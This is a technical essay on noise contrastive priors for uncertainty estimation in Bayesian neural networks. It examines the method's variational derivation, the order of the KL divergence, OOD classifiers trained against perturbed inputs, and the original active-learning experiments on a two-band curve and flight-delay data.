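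Hafner and colleagues suggest that the replacement would be exact if all weight settings that give the same function were grouped together. That would deal with swapped hidden units, but many different functions also share the same value at x̃. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) shows that the KL divergence between whole functions is at most the one between weights, and equal to it if every weight setting gives a different function. The bound therefore remains valid, and may be tighter, with the divergence between functions, so it is safe to ignore redundant weights. The error comes from comparing outputs only at single inputs, which can understate the divergence between whole functions, because that divergence is the largest value obtainable from any finite set of inputs.

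With too small a penalty, the objective can exceed the log probability that it is supposed to bound. For example, suppose a model has two features and a standard normal prior on both weights. The training input activates only the first feature, and the perturbed inputs activate only the second. The true output is 0 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. The log probability of the output is then −0.92. But the penalty at the perturbed inputs depends only on the second weight, so q can fix the first weight at exactly 0 without increasing the penalty, and the objective rises to 1.38. A real network shares features between the two kinds of input, which limits this effect, but the derivation doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

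Burt and colleagues measured the effect of a similar shortcut in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior can be calculated. They tested an objective proposed by Shengyang Sun and colleagues, which averages the KL divergence over randomly chosen sets of inputs. With 20 features and 40 points from a curve, the exact penalty can recover the true posterior, but all the sampled versions overfitted. Drawing a new set of inputs at each training step came closer to the true posterior than keeping one set throughout. An NCP compares outputs at one input at a time, and the divergence at a single input is never larger than the divergence at a set containing that input. I would expect an NCP with the same prior to overfit at least as easily, though NCPs usually have a wider output prior than the data require.

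The appendix also applies the full penalty to every example. In the standard bound for a whole data set, the log probabilities of all N outputs add up, and the KL divergence counts once. In the appendix each pair has a KL divergence of its own. The distribution q that maximises the weight-space version is

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) · [ Πₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) ]^(1/N),

so the N observations together carry as much weight as one. Suppose we measure a constant 100 times with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, starting from a standard normal prior. Bayes' rule gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.01. The formula above gives 0.1, about the same as after a single measurement. This is still a bound on the average log probability of single examples, but maximising it does not approximate the posterior for the whole data set.

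### What the output prior leaves open

If we set the derivation aside and treat the output prior as a direct statement of belief, then with μ_y = 0 and σ_y = 1 it describes the mean at each input as a standard normal variable. Very different priors over functions fit this description. One contains only flat lines, with a height drawn from a standard normal. Another draws the value at each input independently from a standard normal. Learning the exact value at one input determines the whole function under the flat-line prior, but gives no information about the other inputs under the independent one. Both priors match the output prior at every input, so the NCP term cannot distinguish them.

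In the BNN version, the learned features decide how outputs vary together:

Cov[ μ(x), μ(x′) ] = Σₖ hₖ(x) hₖ(x′) sₖ².

An NCP trains this sum only for x = x′, where it is the variance. How much a new label should reduce uncertainty at other inputs therefore depends on the network and its training. This limits an NCP as a prior for active learning, where one wants to know what a label would reveal about the rest of the function. *Scalable Training of Inference Networks for Gaussian-Process Models* (2019) lists NCPs among several function-based methods that are difficult to train on small batches, and describes keeping meaningful correlations between outputs on large data sets as an unsolved problem.

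A Gaussian process would specify the correlations missing from the output prior, but training would then need a KL divergence between distributions over whole functions. Burt and colleagues prove that this divergence is infinite for ordinary neural networks, in either order, if the Gaussian process is non-degenerate (meaning that its values at arbitrarily many inputs can vary without fixing one another). This happens because a network has a finite number of weights. At more inputs than it has weights, its outputs can reach only a small part of the possible combinations, and the Gaussian process gives that part zero probability. The divergence is infinite even between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer but different widths. An NCP avoids this problem by comparing distributions at one input at a time.

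Later methods keep a prior over whole functions but change other parts of the method. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defines both the prior and the approximate posterior through distributions over the weights of the same network, so the divergence between them is finite whenever the divergence between their weight distributions is. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) keeps a Gaussian prior over functions but drops the requirement that a fixed number of parameters describe the posterior.

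The input prior consists of perturbed training inputs, so one cannot write it down before collecting them. This departs only mildly from Bayesian practice, because a regression model takes its inputs as given. Using the labels is a more serious departure. With μ_y = y, the loss uses each label twice, once in the data-fit term and once as the centre of the output prior. The second use pulls the predicted mean at x̃ towards y as a measurement with variance v would, where v is the model's own epistemic variance at x̃. The pull is therefore weaker where the network is more uncertain. In active learning, this prior also changes with every new label. Statisticians call fitting a prior to the data empirical Bayes, and that seems a better description of this choice than a belief held in advance.

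### The order of the KL divergence

The variational bound contains KL(model ‖ prior), but the NCP loss uses KL(prior ‖ model). So even if every step of the derivation were exact, it would give a different penalty from the one NCP uses. The table compares the two penalties for an output prior with standard deviation 1 and a predicted mean 0.2 from the prior's centre.

| Standard deviation of the model's mean | KL(prior ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ prior) |
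|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.2 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 47.2 |

Putting the prior first in the KL divergence penalizes the model heavily for being too confident and lightly for being too uncertain, while putting the model first does the reverse. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient that raises the variance is about 100 times larger with the prior first. This order therefore suits the purpose of an NCP, regardless of which order the derivation supports.

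According to the tutorial, the inventors of NCPs found no significant difference between the two orders. This is plausible for perturbed inputs outside the data, where little competes with the NCP term. For a fixed mean, the best variance is σ_y² with the model first, and σ_y² plus the squared gap between the means with the NCP order. If the gap is small, both orders lead to nearly the same error bars. They differ more with μ_y = y when nearby labels disagree. Halfway between labels of 1 and −1, the best variance is 1 with the model first and 2 with the NCP order.

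The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence made a large difference in a related method for classification. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) studied networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. The training target for a familiar image is concentrated on its labelled class, and the target for an OOD image is flat. Where classes overlap, similar images have targets concentrated on different classes. With the target first, training fits one distribution to a mixture of these targets, so the fitted distribution spreads out to cover them all and resembles the output for an OOD image. With the model first, the targets combine into a distribution with a single peak between them.

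On an artificial problem with three overlapping classes, Malinin and Gales found that the target-first network had higher epistemic uncertainty along the class boundaries than outside the data. It was also less accurate on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 14.7%, compared with 7.5% for the model-first network and 8.0% for an ordinary one. On handwritten digits, whose classes overlap little, the error rates were 0.6% and 0.5%.

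These results do not transfer directly to NCPs. Malinin and Gales note that the target-first order is sensible when one knows the correct target distribution for every input, and an NCP with μ_y = 0 has a single target at every perturbed input. But many perturbed inputs land among the training data, where the data-fit term favours narrow error bars and the NCP term favours wide ones. The order of the KL divergence affects how training balances the two terms.

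### How much uncertainty remains inside the data

The earlier calculation of the best variance inside the data held the noise output fixed. A more general idealised version lets the network choose the predicted mean, its epistemic variance v and the noise output s freely at every input. Let τ² be the true noise variance, and let A be σ_y² plus the squared gap between the predicted mean and the centre of the output prior. Let ρ be the density of training inputs at x, divided by γ times the density of perturbed inputs there. If the predicted mean is correct, the part of the loss that depends on v and s is proportional to

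ρ [ ½ ln s + (τ² + v)/(2s) ] + ½ [ ln v + A/v ].

The best noise output is s = τ² + v. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

(ρ + 1)v² + (τ² − A)v − Aτ² = 0.

With the model first in the KL divergence, the same steps give

v² + (τ² + (ρ − 1)σ_y²)v − σ_y²τ² = 0.

The table shows the solutions for τ² = 0.01 and A = σ_y² = 1.

| ρ | v with the prior first, as in an NCP | v with the model first |
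|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.00010 |
| 1000 | 0.0037 | 0.00001 |

At ρ = 10, the NCP order gives standard deviations of 0.31 for the epistemic part and 0.33 for the noise output, when the true noise is 0.1. The model-first order gives an epistemic standard deviation of only 0.03. The two orders can therefore differ greatly inside the data even when they agree outside it, so a test that uses mainly OOD inputs might miss the difference.

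The predicted mean also shifts. At the optimum it lies a fraction v/A of the way from the true mean to the centre of the output prior, or about 10% at ρ = 10, and the squared error from this shift adds to τ². With μ_y = y, the shift is small if the function is nearly flat over a distance of σ_x, because the true mean and the prior's centre almost coincide. With μ_y = 0, the shift grows with the distance between the true output and the average.

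In a wide region full of training data, the perturbed inputs are about as dense as the training inputs, so ρ is roughly 1/γ. This is about 1 for Hafner and colleagues' printed loss, which has no γ, and about 10 for the tutorial, which sets γ to 0.1. ρ is higher if the noise moves many inputs out of the region, as often happens with many input variables. For independent standard normal inputs in d dimensions, ρ at the centre of the data is (1 + σ_x²)^(d/2) / γ. With γ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, this is about 1.5 for 8 variables and 117 for 100.

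Collecting more data does not increase ρ, because every new training input comes with its own perturbed copy. The ratio between the two densities stays the same, and so does the best value of v. By contrast, the variance of a Bayesian posterior falls roughly as τ²/n when we measure the same quantity n times. The NCP loss as printed therefore does not let epistemic uncertainty shrink to zero, even with unlimited data. An active learner would keep assigning some value to labels from well-sampled regions, where the estimated information gain is still 0.32 at ρ = 10.

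For its plain BNN, the tutorial's code divides the weight penalty by the number of batches, so the penalty has a fixed total weight (here 0.1) over one pass through the data, however large the data set. The NCP penalty has a fixed weight of 0.1 for each example, so its total weight over one pass is 4 with 40 points and would be 400 with 4,000.

The shared features of a real network might make v lower or higher inside the data than these figures, depending on what the features can distinguish. Making γ proportional to 1/N fixes the scaling, because the imaginary data then have a fixed total weight, as in the Beta example. In the idealised model, v then falls towards zero inside the data, eventually as 1/√N with the prior first and as 1/N with the model first. Where there are no training inputs, ρ is zero and the best variance is A for any positive γ. In practice, though, a small γ may give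 the NCP term too little influence over the shared weights to keep the error bars wide there.

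## Can a network be trained to label unfamiliar inputs directly?

In a BNN with an NCP, disagreement among candidate functions indicates that an input is unfamiliar. Hafner and colleagues also built a simpler model, in which every weight has a single value and the network directly outputs the probability that its input is OOD. They trained that output as a classifier, with training inputs in one class and perturbed inputs in the other.

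### Learning a density by comparison

The idea comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010) to estimate the probability density of a data set. Suppose the data have an unknown density p_d, and we draw an equal number of noise samples from a density p_n that we can calculate. The best possible classifier for telling data from noise gives an input x the probability p_d(x) / (p_d(x) + p_n(x)) of being data. Dividing this output by one minus itself gives the ratio p_d/p_n, and multiplying that by p_n gives p_d. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), they prove that with unlimited data, the method gives the correct density if the noise covers every region where data occur. They recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier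 can recognise very different noise without learning much about the data's structure.

An NCP also uses artificial noise, preferably close to the data. It does not estimate a density, and its Bayesian version has no classifier. It could not use the last step above, because the density of its noise is a blurred version of the data density, which is unknown.

An OOD classifier also uses noise differently from noise-contrastive estimation. Its noise stands for unfamiliar inputs, so it would learn nothing from noise distributed exactly like the data. In noise-contrastive estimation the noise is only a reference, and it does no harm if it overlaps the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that with equal sample sizes and noise distributed exactly like the data, the variance of the estimates is only twice that of maximum likelihood.

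### The model and its loss

The OOD classifier model assumes a hidden variable o for each input, which is 1 if the input is OOD and 0 otherwise:

o ~ Bernoulli(π(x)),

y ~ Normal(μ(x), σ²(x)) if o = 0,

y ~ Normal(μ_y, σ_y²) if o = 1.

One network computes everything, with one output layer for μ and σ² and another for the OOD probability π. Since nobody knows o for a new input, the predictive distribution is a mixture:

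p(y | x) = (1 − π(x)) · Normal(y; μ(x), σ²(x)) + π(x) · Normal(y; μ_y, σ_y²).

During training, Hafner and colleagues set o to 0 at every training input and to 1 at every perturbed input. The loss for one training pair and its perturbed copy is

L = −ln Normal(y; μ(x), σ²(x)) − ln(1 − π(x)) − ln π(x̃).

The first term is the usual NLPD, which trains the prediction and the noise estimate at training inputs only. The second penalises a high OOD probability π at a training input, rising from 0.01 when π is 0.01 to 4.6 when π is 0.99. The third, the NCP term, penalises a low OOD probability at a perturbed input in the same way. The last two terms together are the standard loss for a two-class classifier.

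If μ_y and σ_y are fixed, they do not appear in the loss, so the user can change the width of the output prior after training. The user can also replace μ_y with the network's own prediction μ(x), which Hafner and colleagues suggest might generalise better. Unfamiliar inputs then get the same prediction with wider error bars.

The mixture can greatly reduce the NLPD penalty for a confident error, even when the OOD probability is small. Suppose σ is 0.1, σ_y is 1 and both distributions have the same centre. If the prediction misses by 1, the network's own distribution gives an NLPD of 48.6. An OOD probability of 0.01 reduces this to 6.0, and an OOD probability of 0.5 reduces it to 2.1. If the prediction is exactly right, an OOD probability of 0.5 raises the NLPD by 0.6. A crude classifier can therefore prevent very bad scores, so a good NLPD from this model is weak evidence that π is accurate.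 On the full flight-delay data, the model scored about the same as the BNN with an NCP.

### What the ideal classifier outputs

Let p(x) be the density of training inputs and q(x) the density of perturbed inputs. If the network could choose π freely at every input, its choice at x would affect only

−p(x) ln(1 − π) − q(x) ln π.

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − π) = q/π, so the best output is

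π*(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x)).

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues derive the same result for any pair of familiar and OOD training distributions. They note that the result is undefined where neither kind of input occurs.

For example, suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then p is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, and q is the uniform density blurred by the noise.

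| Input x | Density of perturbed inputs | Ideal OOD probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| just above 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| just below 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.16 | 1 |

The ideal classifier does no better than chance at the centre of the data. Hafner and colleagues' poster describes the perturbed inputs as OOD but near the boundary of the data, yet about 92% of them fall inside the interval in this example. Those inputs are indistinguishable from training inputs, but the loss still labels them OOD.

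The OOD probability also falls towards the edge of the data before it jumps to 1. Fewer perturbed inputs land near the edge because there are no training inputs beyond it to perturb. Within the data, the ideal classifier is therefore most confident that an input is familiar near the edge, where more caution would be better. A real network might not learn this dip, because it lowers the loss very little. An output of 0.5 everywhere gives a total loss of 1.386 on the two classifier terms. Changing the output to 1 outside the interval lowers the loss to 1.331, and adding the dip lowers it only to 1.324.

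The dip comes from the sharp edge. With standard normal training inputs and a noise variance of 0.1, the ideal OOD probability rises steadily but slowly with distance from the centre. It is 0.49 at the centre, 0.53 at two standard deviations, 0.66 at four and 0.83 at six. An input four standard deviations out is extremely rare in the training data, so an OOD probability of 0.66 understates how unusual it is.

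### Reading the output as a probability

The value 0.5 at the centre is the probability that an input there is a perturbed copy, when training inputs and perturbed copies are equally common. It does not mean that half of such inputs will be unfamiliar in use. If we give the NCP term a weight γ, the ideal output becomes γq/(γq + p). With γ = 0.1, the OOD probability in the uniform example is 0.09 at the centre and 0.05 just inside the edge, although the data have not changed. The order of the inputs stays the same for any γ, so the output might still work as a ranking.

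The predictions, however, depend on the value of π, not just on how it ranks inputs. With σ = 0.1 and σ_y = 1, an OOD probability of 0.5 gives the mixture a standard deviation of 0.71 at the centre of the data, about seven times that of the true noise. If μ_y is 0, the mixture's mean is also half the mean μ(x) that the network predicts. Centring the wide distribution on μ(x) corrects the mean, but the standard deviation is still too large.

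In active learning, Hafner and colleagues replace the epistemic variance v in the information-gain formula with the classifier's output π. A perfectly trained classifier would output π = 0.5 in the middle of well-sampled data and π = 1 outside it. At a noise standard deviation of 0.1, these outputs give information gains of 2.0 and 2.3, so the familiar input would score almost as high as the unfamiliar one.

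### How a finite training set changes the answer

The ideal output depends on training inputs filling the interval continuously. A real training set has only N separate points, and every training step draws fresh noise, so a perturbed input almost never lands exactly on a training input. A network that is flexible enough can therefore output 0 in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point and 1 everywhere else, which brings the two classifier terms close to zero instead of 1.324.

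*Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020) describes this failure in networks that estimate density ratios. When the networks were flexible, the estimated ratio at the training points tended to climb to the largest value the model could output. This also happened with the logistic loss, which the OOD classifier uses, and capping the ratio did not solve it. Kato and Teshima change the loss so that an implausibly large ratio no longer lowers it, but this requires a rough upper bound on the true ratio. In the uniform example p/q never exceeds 2, whereas for real data the user would have to guess the bound.

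How far a network goes in marking out a separate region around each training input depends on how crowded the inputs are. Forty points on [0, 1] are about 0.025 apart, so a network would have to switch between 0 and 1 many times within one standard deviation of the noise, which a small network is unlikely to manage. The task is much easier with more input variables and fewer points. For ten training inputs drawn from independent standard normals in eight dimensions, the typical distance between two of them is about 4, while noise with a variance of 0.1 moves an input by only about 0.9. That leaves plenty of room for a separate region around each one.

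A new input from the same distribution would usually fall outside those islands and get a high OOD probability. That may be reasonable for active learning with only ten labels, since they give little information about the space between them. But an OOD probability of 0.5 can then reflect heavy overlap with the noise in one data set and partial memorisation in another. It is hard to tell which without held-out familiar inputs, to which a memorising classifier would give much higher OOD probabilities than to the training set.

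### When the noise is too easy to recognise

Data such as images raise the opposite problem, because adding noise produces combinations of values that never occur. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that density ratios estimated by a classifier are usually accurate when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Above that, they are often badly wrong, and in the paper's test, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

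In the uniform example, the KL divergence from training inputs to perturbed ones is only about 0.1 nats. It grows quickly if the data vary little in some directions. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of these directions and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, each direction adds about 1.8 nats, so twelve are enough to exceed 20 nats.

A classifier with such an easy task can stop learning early. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that a network can separate images from noise very accurately without learning meaningful information about images, at which point its weights practically stop changing. A classifier that has learned to detect graininess can flag unfamiliar inputs that look noisy, but it might label an unfamiliar photograph familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues make a similar objection to training against uniform noise. They show that the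 ideal classifier for this task ranks inputs exactly as the data density does, and argue that neither the classifier nor the density should be expected to reveal much about images from other classes.

The classifier may still be convenient for estimating a density ratio. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) proposes it as a replacement for methods that train one or two generative models to estimate densities and then compare them. A binary classifier gives the ratio directly, with much less training. Choosing the noise is still the difficult part.

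### A noise class for robot maps

Noise can cover the whole input space if that space is small and has known borders, as in robot mapping. A robot measures points in a room and predicts whether other positions are free or occupied. *ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) adds an "uncertain" class to such a map and trains that class on points drawn at random from the environment.

ContraMap builds on Hilbert maps, which describe a position by its closeness to many fixed reference points and pass these features to a simple classifier. For a map with two classes, free and occupied, ContraMap has three outputs, and the third gives the uncertainty score at any position in a single forward pass. In two-dimensional maps, Le and Zhi use as many noise points as measurements and spread them evenly over the area.

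Uniform noise removes the dip at the edge of the data. If the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the noise is uniform on [−1, 2], the ideal score is 0.25 throughout the data and 1 elsewhere. Uniform noise becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With eight variables, if the noise range is three times as wide as the data range in each, only one noise point in 6,561 would fall within the range of the data, and very few would fall just beyond it.

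Le and Zhi argue that their score ranks positions by distance from the data. A well-trained classifier approximates the ideal probability that a position is noise. If the noise density is constant, that probability rises as the data density falls. The score therefore rises with distance if the data density falls with distance. They say this argument justifies the ranking but does not justify treating the score as a calibrated probability.

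The last step is weaker than it looks, because distance here means the average distance to all the training data. For example, if two bands of training inputs are each 0.4 wide, with a gap of 0.4 between them, the average distance to the data is 0.40 from the middle of the gap and 0.45 from the middle of a band. By this measure, the middle of the gap is closer to the data than the middle of a band is. The ideal score in the gap is still 1 because the data density there is zero, so ContraMap's score can work in a gap even though the argument from distance does not apply.

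The table compares ContraMap with other mapping methods. AUROC here measures how well a map separates occupied from free positions. Intersection over union (IoU) is the size of the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the size of their union. Higher is better for both.

| Test | Comparison method | Accuracy, ContraMap | Accuracy, comparison | Training time, ContraMap | Training time, comparison |
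|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 2D maps | Bayesian Hilbert maps | AUROC 0.960–0.990 | AUROC 0.958–0.990 | 1.9–3.2 s | 288–790 s |
| Ten outdoor scans | 3D Hilbert maps | IoU 0.841 | IoU 0.810 | 35.9 s | 32.6 s |
| Sixty indoor scenes | 3D Hilbert maps | IoU 0.669 | IoU 0.662 | 36.0 s | 32.1 s |
| Tabletop scenes | V-PRISM (Bayesian) | IoU 0.485 | IoU 0.499 | 9.4 s | 11.3 s |

The extra class reduces accuracy only slightly, and it avoids the computation that Bayesian inference requires. On tabletop scenes, reconstructing the objects took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 230 seconds for V-PRISM. These figures don't measure the uncertainty score, which Le and Zhi evaluate using plots. In the plots, the score is low near measurements and high in hidden or unobserved areas. On three artificial classification problems, they judge that it resembles a Gaussian process more closely than deep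 ensembles and several other methods do.

The tabletop experiment also shows how much the score depends on the noise. Large amounts of noise made the maps worse, so Le and Zhi reduced the number of noise points to 2.5% of the number of real measurements and placed more of them near objects. Where the noise and data densities are equal, the ideal score is 0.5 with equal numbers of noise points and measurements, but only about 0.02 with the smaller amount of noise. A threshold chosen for one kind of map would therefore fail on the other. Concentrating the noise near objects also violates the assumption of constant noise density, so the argument for the ordering does not apply to the tabletop scores.

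## What did the original experiments show?

Hafner and colleagues tested NCPs mainly in active learning, where they compared four models. The deterministic network has a single value for every weight and outputs a mean and a variance. BBB has uncertain weights in the last layer, with an independent normal prior. BBB+NCP is the same network trained with the NCP term. ODC+NCP is the OOD classifier model.

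BBB and BBB+NCP differ only in their penalty, so comparing them is the cleanest test of an NCP. For ODC+NCP, the natural comparison is the deterministic network, which is the same model without the OOD output.

### Choosing which inputs to label

The models choose inputs by expected information gain, which is the amount by which a new label should reduce uncertainty about the weights. It equals the entropy of the predicted output minus the entropy that would remain if the weights were known. A normal distribution with variance s has entropy ½ ln(2πe·s). The prediction has variance v + σ², where v is the epistemic variance and σ² the noise variance. With known weights only σ² remains, so

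gain = ½ ln(2πe(v + σ²)) − ½ ln(2πeσ²) = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

For a last layer with normally distributed weights, this is exact as long as the hidden layers stay fixed.

A learner that always picked the inputs with the highest information gain would tend to fill a batch with near-duplicates. Hafner and colleagues instead draw inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to a power of 1 + v/σ², where v is the epistemic variance and σ² is the noise variance. Suppose two inputs both have an epistemic variance of 0.5, but the noise variance is 0.1 at the first and 1 at the second. Then 1 + v/σ² is 6 at the first and 1.5 at the second, so with a power of 1 the learner is four times as likely to pick the first.

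The 2018 and 2019 versions of the paper raise the scores to different powers. The 2019 version uses 1/τ, where τ is a temperature of 0.5, so the learner squares the scores. Scores of 6 and 1.5 become 36 and 2.25, which makes the quieter input sixteen times as likely to be drawn. Sampling with a temperature usually means drawing in proportion to exp(gain/τ). Because the gain includes a factor of ½, that would give a power of 1/(2τ), or 1. The choice matters when informative inputs are rare. If 100 candidates score 6 and 900 score 1.5, the 100 receive 31% of the draws with a power of 1 and 64% with a power of 2. For anyone repeating the experiments, the released code is the better source for the power.

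Two of the models have no epistemic variance to put into the formula. ODC+NCP uses its OOD probability instead. For the deterministic network, Hafner and colleagues use the variance of the predicted output, which is just σ², as a proxy. Substituting σ² for v would make 1 + v/σ² equal to 2 at every input, so the network would choose at random. Using σ² as the whole score would make it choose the noisiest inputs. Neither rule is based on what the network doesn't know, so this baseline is at a disadvantage in choosing which inputs to label as well as in predicting.

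Expected information gain also has a weakness that affects every model here. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that learning as much as possible about the weights need not improve predictions. The most common version of the score doesn't account for which inputs the model will be used on, so it can favour labels of little relevance. They propose measuring the information gained about predictions instead. This matters for NCPs because they are designed to raise epistemic uncertainty at unusual inputs, and in a large pool some of those inputs may have little bearing on the test set.

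### The two-band task

Hafner and colleagues ran active learning on an artificial curve and on a large set of flight records. They used these settings:

| Setting | Two-band task | Flight delays |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | 1 | 8 |
| Hidden layers | 2 × 200 units | 2 × 50 units |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Labels at the start | 10 | 10 |
| New labels | 1 every 1,000 epochs | 10 every 50 epochs |
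| Variance of the input noise | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Runs | 20 | 10 |

(An epoch is one pass through the labelled data. With ten labels and a batch size of 10, it is a single training step.)

On the artificial curve, a sloping sine wave, the models can acquire labels only inside the two bands, but they are tested on every point they were not trained on, including those between and beyond the bands.

The two baselines, a deterministic network and BBB, overfitted badly while they had few labels. BBB did better than the deterministic network, and both NCP models did better than BBB. The NCP models' RMSE fell as labels accumulated. In plots of the final predictions, the deterministic network and BBB had narrow error bars outside the bands, although BBB did separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. The NCP models had wide error bars there, and those of BBB+NCP varied smoothly with x.

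The NCP results appear as curves, but Hafner and colleagues give figures for the baselines, from a separate set of five runs per model:

| Baseline | RMSE | NLPD |
|---|---|---|
| BBB | 0.75 ± 0.31 | 10.29 ± 8.05 |
| Deterministic network | 1.46 ± 0.64 | 1.3 × 10⁸ ± 1.7 × 10⁸ |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. For the deterministic network's NLPD, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so one or two runs probably account for most of that average.

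An NLPD of 1.3 × 10⁸ corresponds to an error of about 16,000 predicted standard deviations. If every error were 1.46, the predicted standard deviation would have to be about 0.00009. This happens when a network's curve passes through all ten points and its predicted variance shrinks towards zero. BBB's failure is much milder. If every error were 0.75, its NLPD of 10.29 would imply a predicted standard deviation of about 0.16, whereas a predicted standard deviation of 0.75 would give an NLPD of about 1.1. BBB's error bars were therefore too narrow by a factor of very roughly five, though a few extreme points could produce the same average.

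A model can beat BBB's NLPD on this task without learning anything. *Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions* builds its own version of the task from the curve 0.5 sin(25x) + 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. On that curve, predicting 0 with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere would give an RMSE of about 0.5 and an NLPD of about 1.0. If we rescaled the outputs to a variance of 1, the scores would be 1.0 and 1.4. Both NLPDs are far better than BBB's. A low NLPD on this task therefore rules out severe overconfidence, but it does not show that the model is uncertain in the right places, for which the plots are better evidence.

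It is also unclear from this task how much active learning contributed. Hafner and colleagues attribute the baselines' poor results partly to a less informative choice of labels. But the models can only select points inside the bands for labeling, so wide error bars outside the bands cannot directly lead to better data, though they can improve the NLPD even if the labels stay the same. Training all four models on the same labels would have separated the effect of label choice from the effect of the error bars.

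*Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions* reports a similar experiment with 40 fixed training points and no active learning. Its BNN without an NCP was overconfident in the gap, and below x = −0.5 it extrapolated a straight line with too little uncertainty. With an NCP, the epistemic uncertainty was high everywhere outside the bands, and the noise estimate correctly rose with x inside them. This is one run judged from plots, but it suggests that an NCP can widen the error bars even when it doesn't affect which points are labeled.

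### Active learning on flight delays

The flight data set records eight facts about each flight, and the task is to predict the flight's delay in minutes. The models could select any of the 700,000 training flights for labeling. The 100,000 test flights all took place after the training flights, which causes what Hafner and colleagues call a subtle shift between the two sets.

BBB and BBB+NCP had similar NLPD on the flights they had labels for. On the test flights, the NLPD of both baselines grew steadily worse as they overfitted, while the NCP models did much better. BBB+NCP also had the lowest RMSE, and ODC+NCP had a lower RMSE than the deterministic network. All the models that estimated epistemic uncertainty did better than the deterministic network.

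This result matters more than the one from the toy task because the data are real and BBB is a fair baseline. However, the later dates of the test flights probably explain little of it. Ten or even a few hundred labels cover almost none of an eight-dimensional space, so most test flights would differ from the training data even if they had taken place on the same days. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether an NCP prevents overconfidence when labels are scarce.

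The flight result also gives some support to the boundary hypothesis. If the eight variables were independent, noise of this size would leave the perturbed copies much closer to the labelled flights than most test flights are, but the test NLPD still improved. Real flight variables depend on one another (distance and time in the air, for instance), so the actual difference in closeness is probably smaller.

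### How much input noise the method needs

On the two-band task, Hafner and colleagues varied σ_x² from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each setting. They tried normal noise and also uniform noise between −2σ_x and 2σ_x, which has a variance of 4σ_x²/3 and so spreads the inputs slightly more at the same setting. Both kinds of noise worked. ODC+NCP performed well at every setting, but BBB+NCP needed a σ_x² of at least 0.3.

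That threshold is high for such a small problem. A variance of 0.3 means a standard deviation of 0.55, which is wider than either a band or the gap in the tutorial's version of the task. With the main experiment's variance of 0.5, perturbed inputs in that version would be half as dense at the ends of the range, x = ±1, as at its centre, so the NCP term would train the network across almost the whole test range. If the original bands have similar proportions, good results on the toy task are weak evidence for the boundary hypothesis, because the uncertainty hardly has to spread beyond the perturbed inputs.

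The tutorial's own run is more informative. It used a noise standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04) and plotted predictions out to x = ±1.5. Those points are 4.5 noise standard deviations from the nearest band, so perturbed inputs almost never reach them, yet the epistemic uncertainty there was still high. This is easy to achieve in one dimension, though, because the features of a leaky ReLU network change linearly far from the data. The epistemic variance adds up their squares, so it usually grows with distance anyway.

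The run also shows that 0.3 is not a general minimum. The tutorial started with 40 labels instead of 10, gave the NCP term a weight of 0.1, and added a penalty on the noise output. Any of these differences might explain why much smaller noise was enough.

On flight delays, the 2019 version reports that BBB+NCP had the best NLPD only with noise below 0.6. For ODC+NCP, choosing the noise size meant trading off NLPD against RMSE. A figure caption in the same version and the poster by Hafner and colleagues both claim improvements "in all settings". That is compatible with the 0.6 limit if ODC+NCP had the best NLPD at larger noise sizes and BBB+NCP still improved on the baselines.

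The method can fairly be called "robust" in the sense that a wide range of noise levels worked on each task, but the ranges differ. The variance of 0.1 that Hafner and colleagues chose for flights is too small for BBB+NCP on the toy task, and a variance of 0.8 works on the toy task, but with it BBB+NCP loses its lead on flights. Someone with a new data set would have to find a suitable value, and held-out data similar to the training data might not reveal a bad choice, because the noise is meant to change predictions far from that data.

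### Training on all 700,000 flights

Hafner and colleagues also trained larger networks, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, on all the training flights at once to see whether the method scales. They compared their results with those reported in earlier papers. The best earlier method on both scores was a Mondrian forest, an ensemble of randomised decision trees.

| Method | RMSE in minutes | NLPD |
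|---|---|---|
| Mondrian forest | 26.57 | 4.89 |
| BBB | 24.59 | 4.38 |
| BBB+NCP | 24.71 | 4.38 |
| ODC+NCP | 24.68 | 4.38 |

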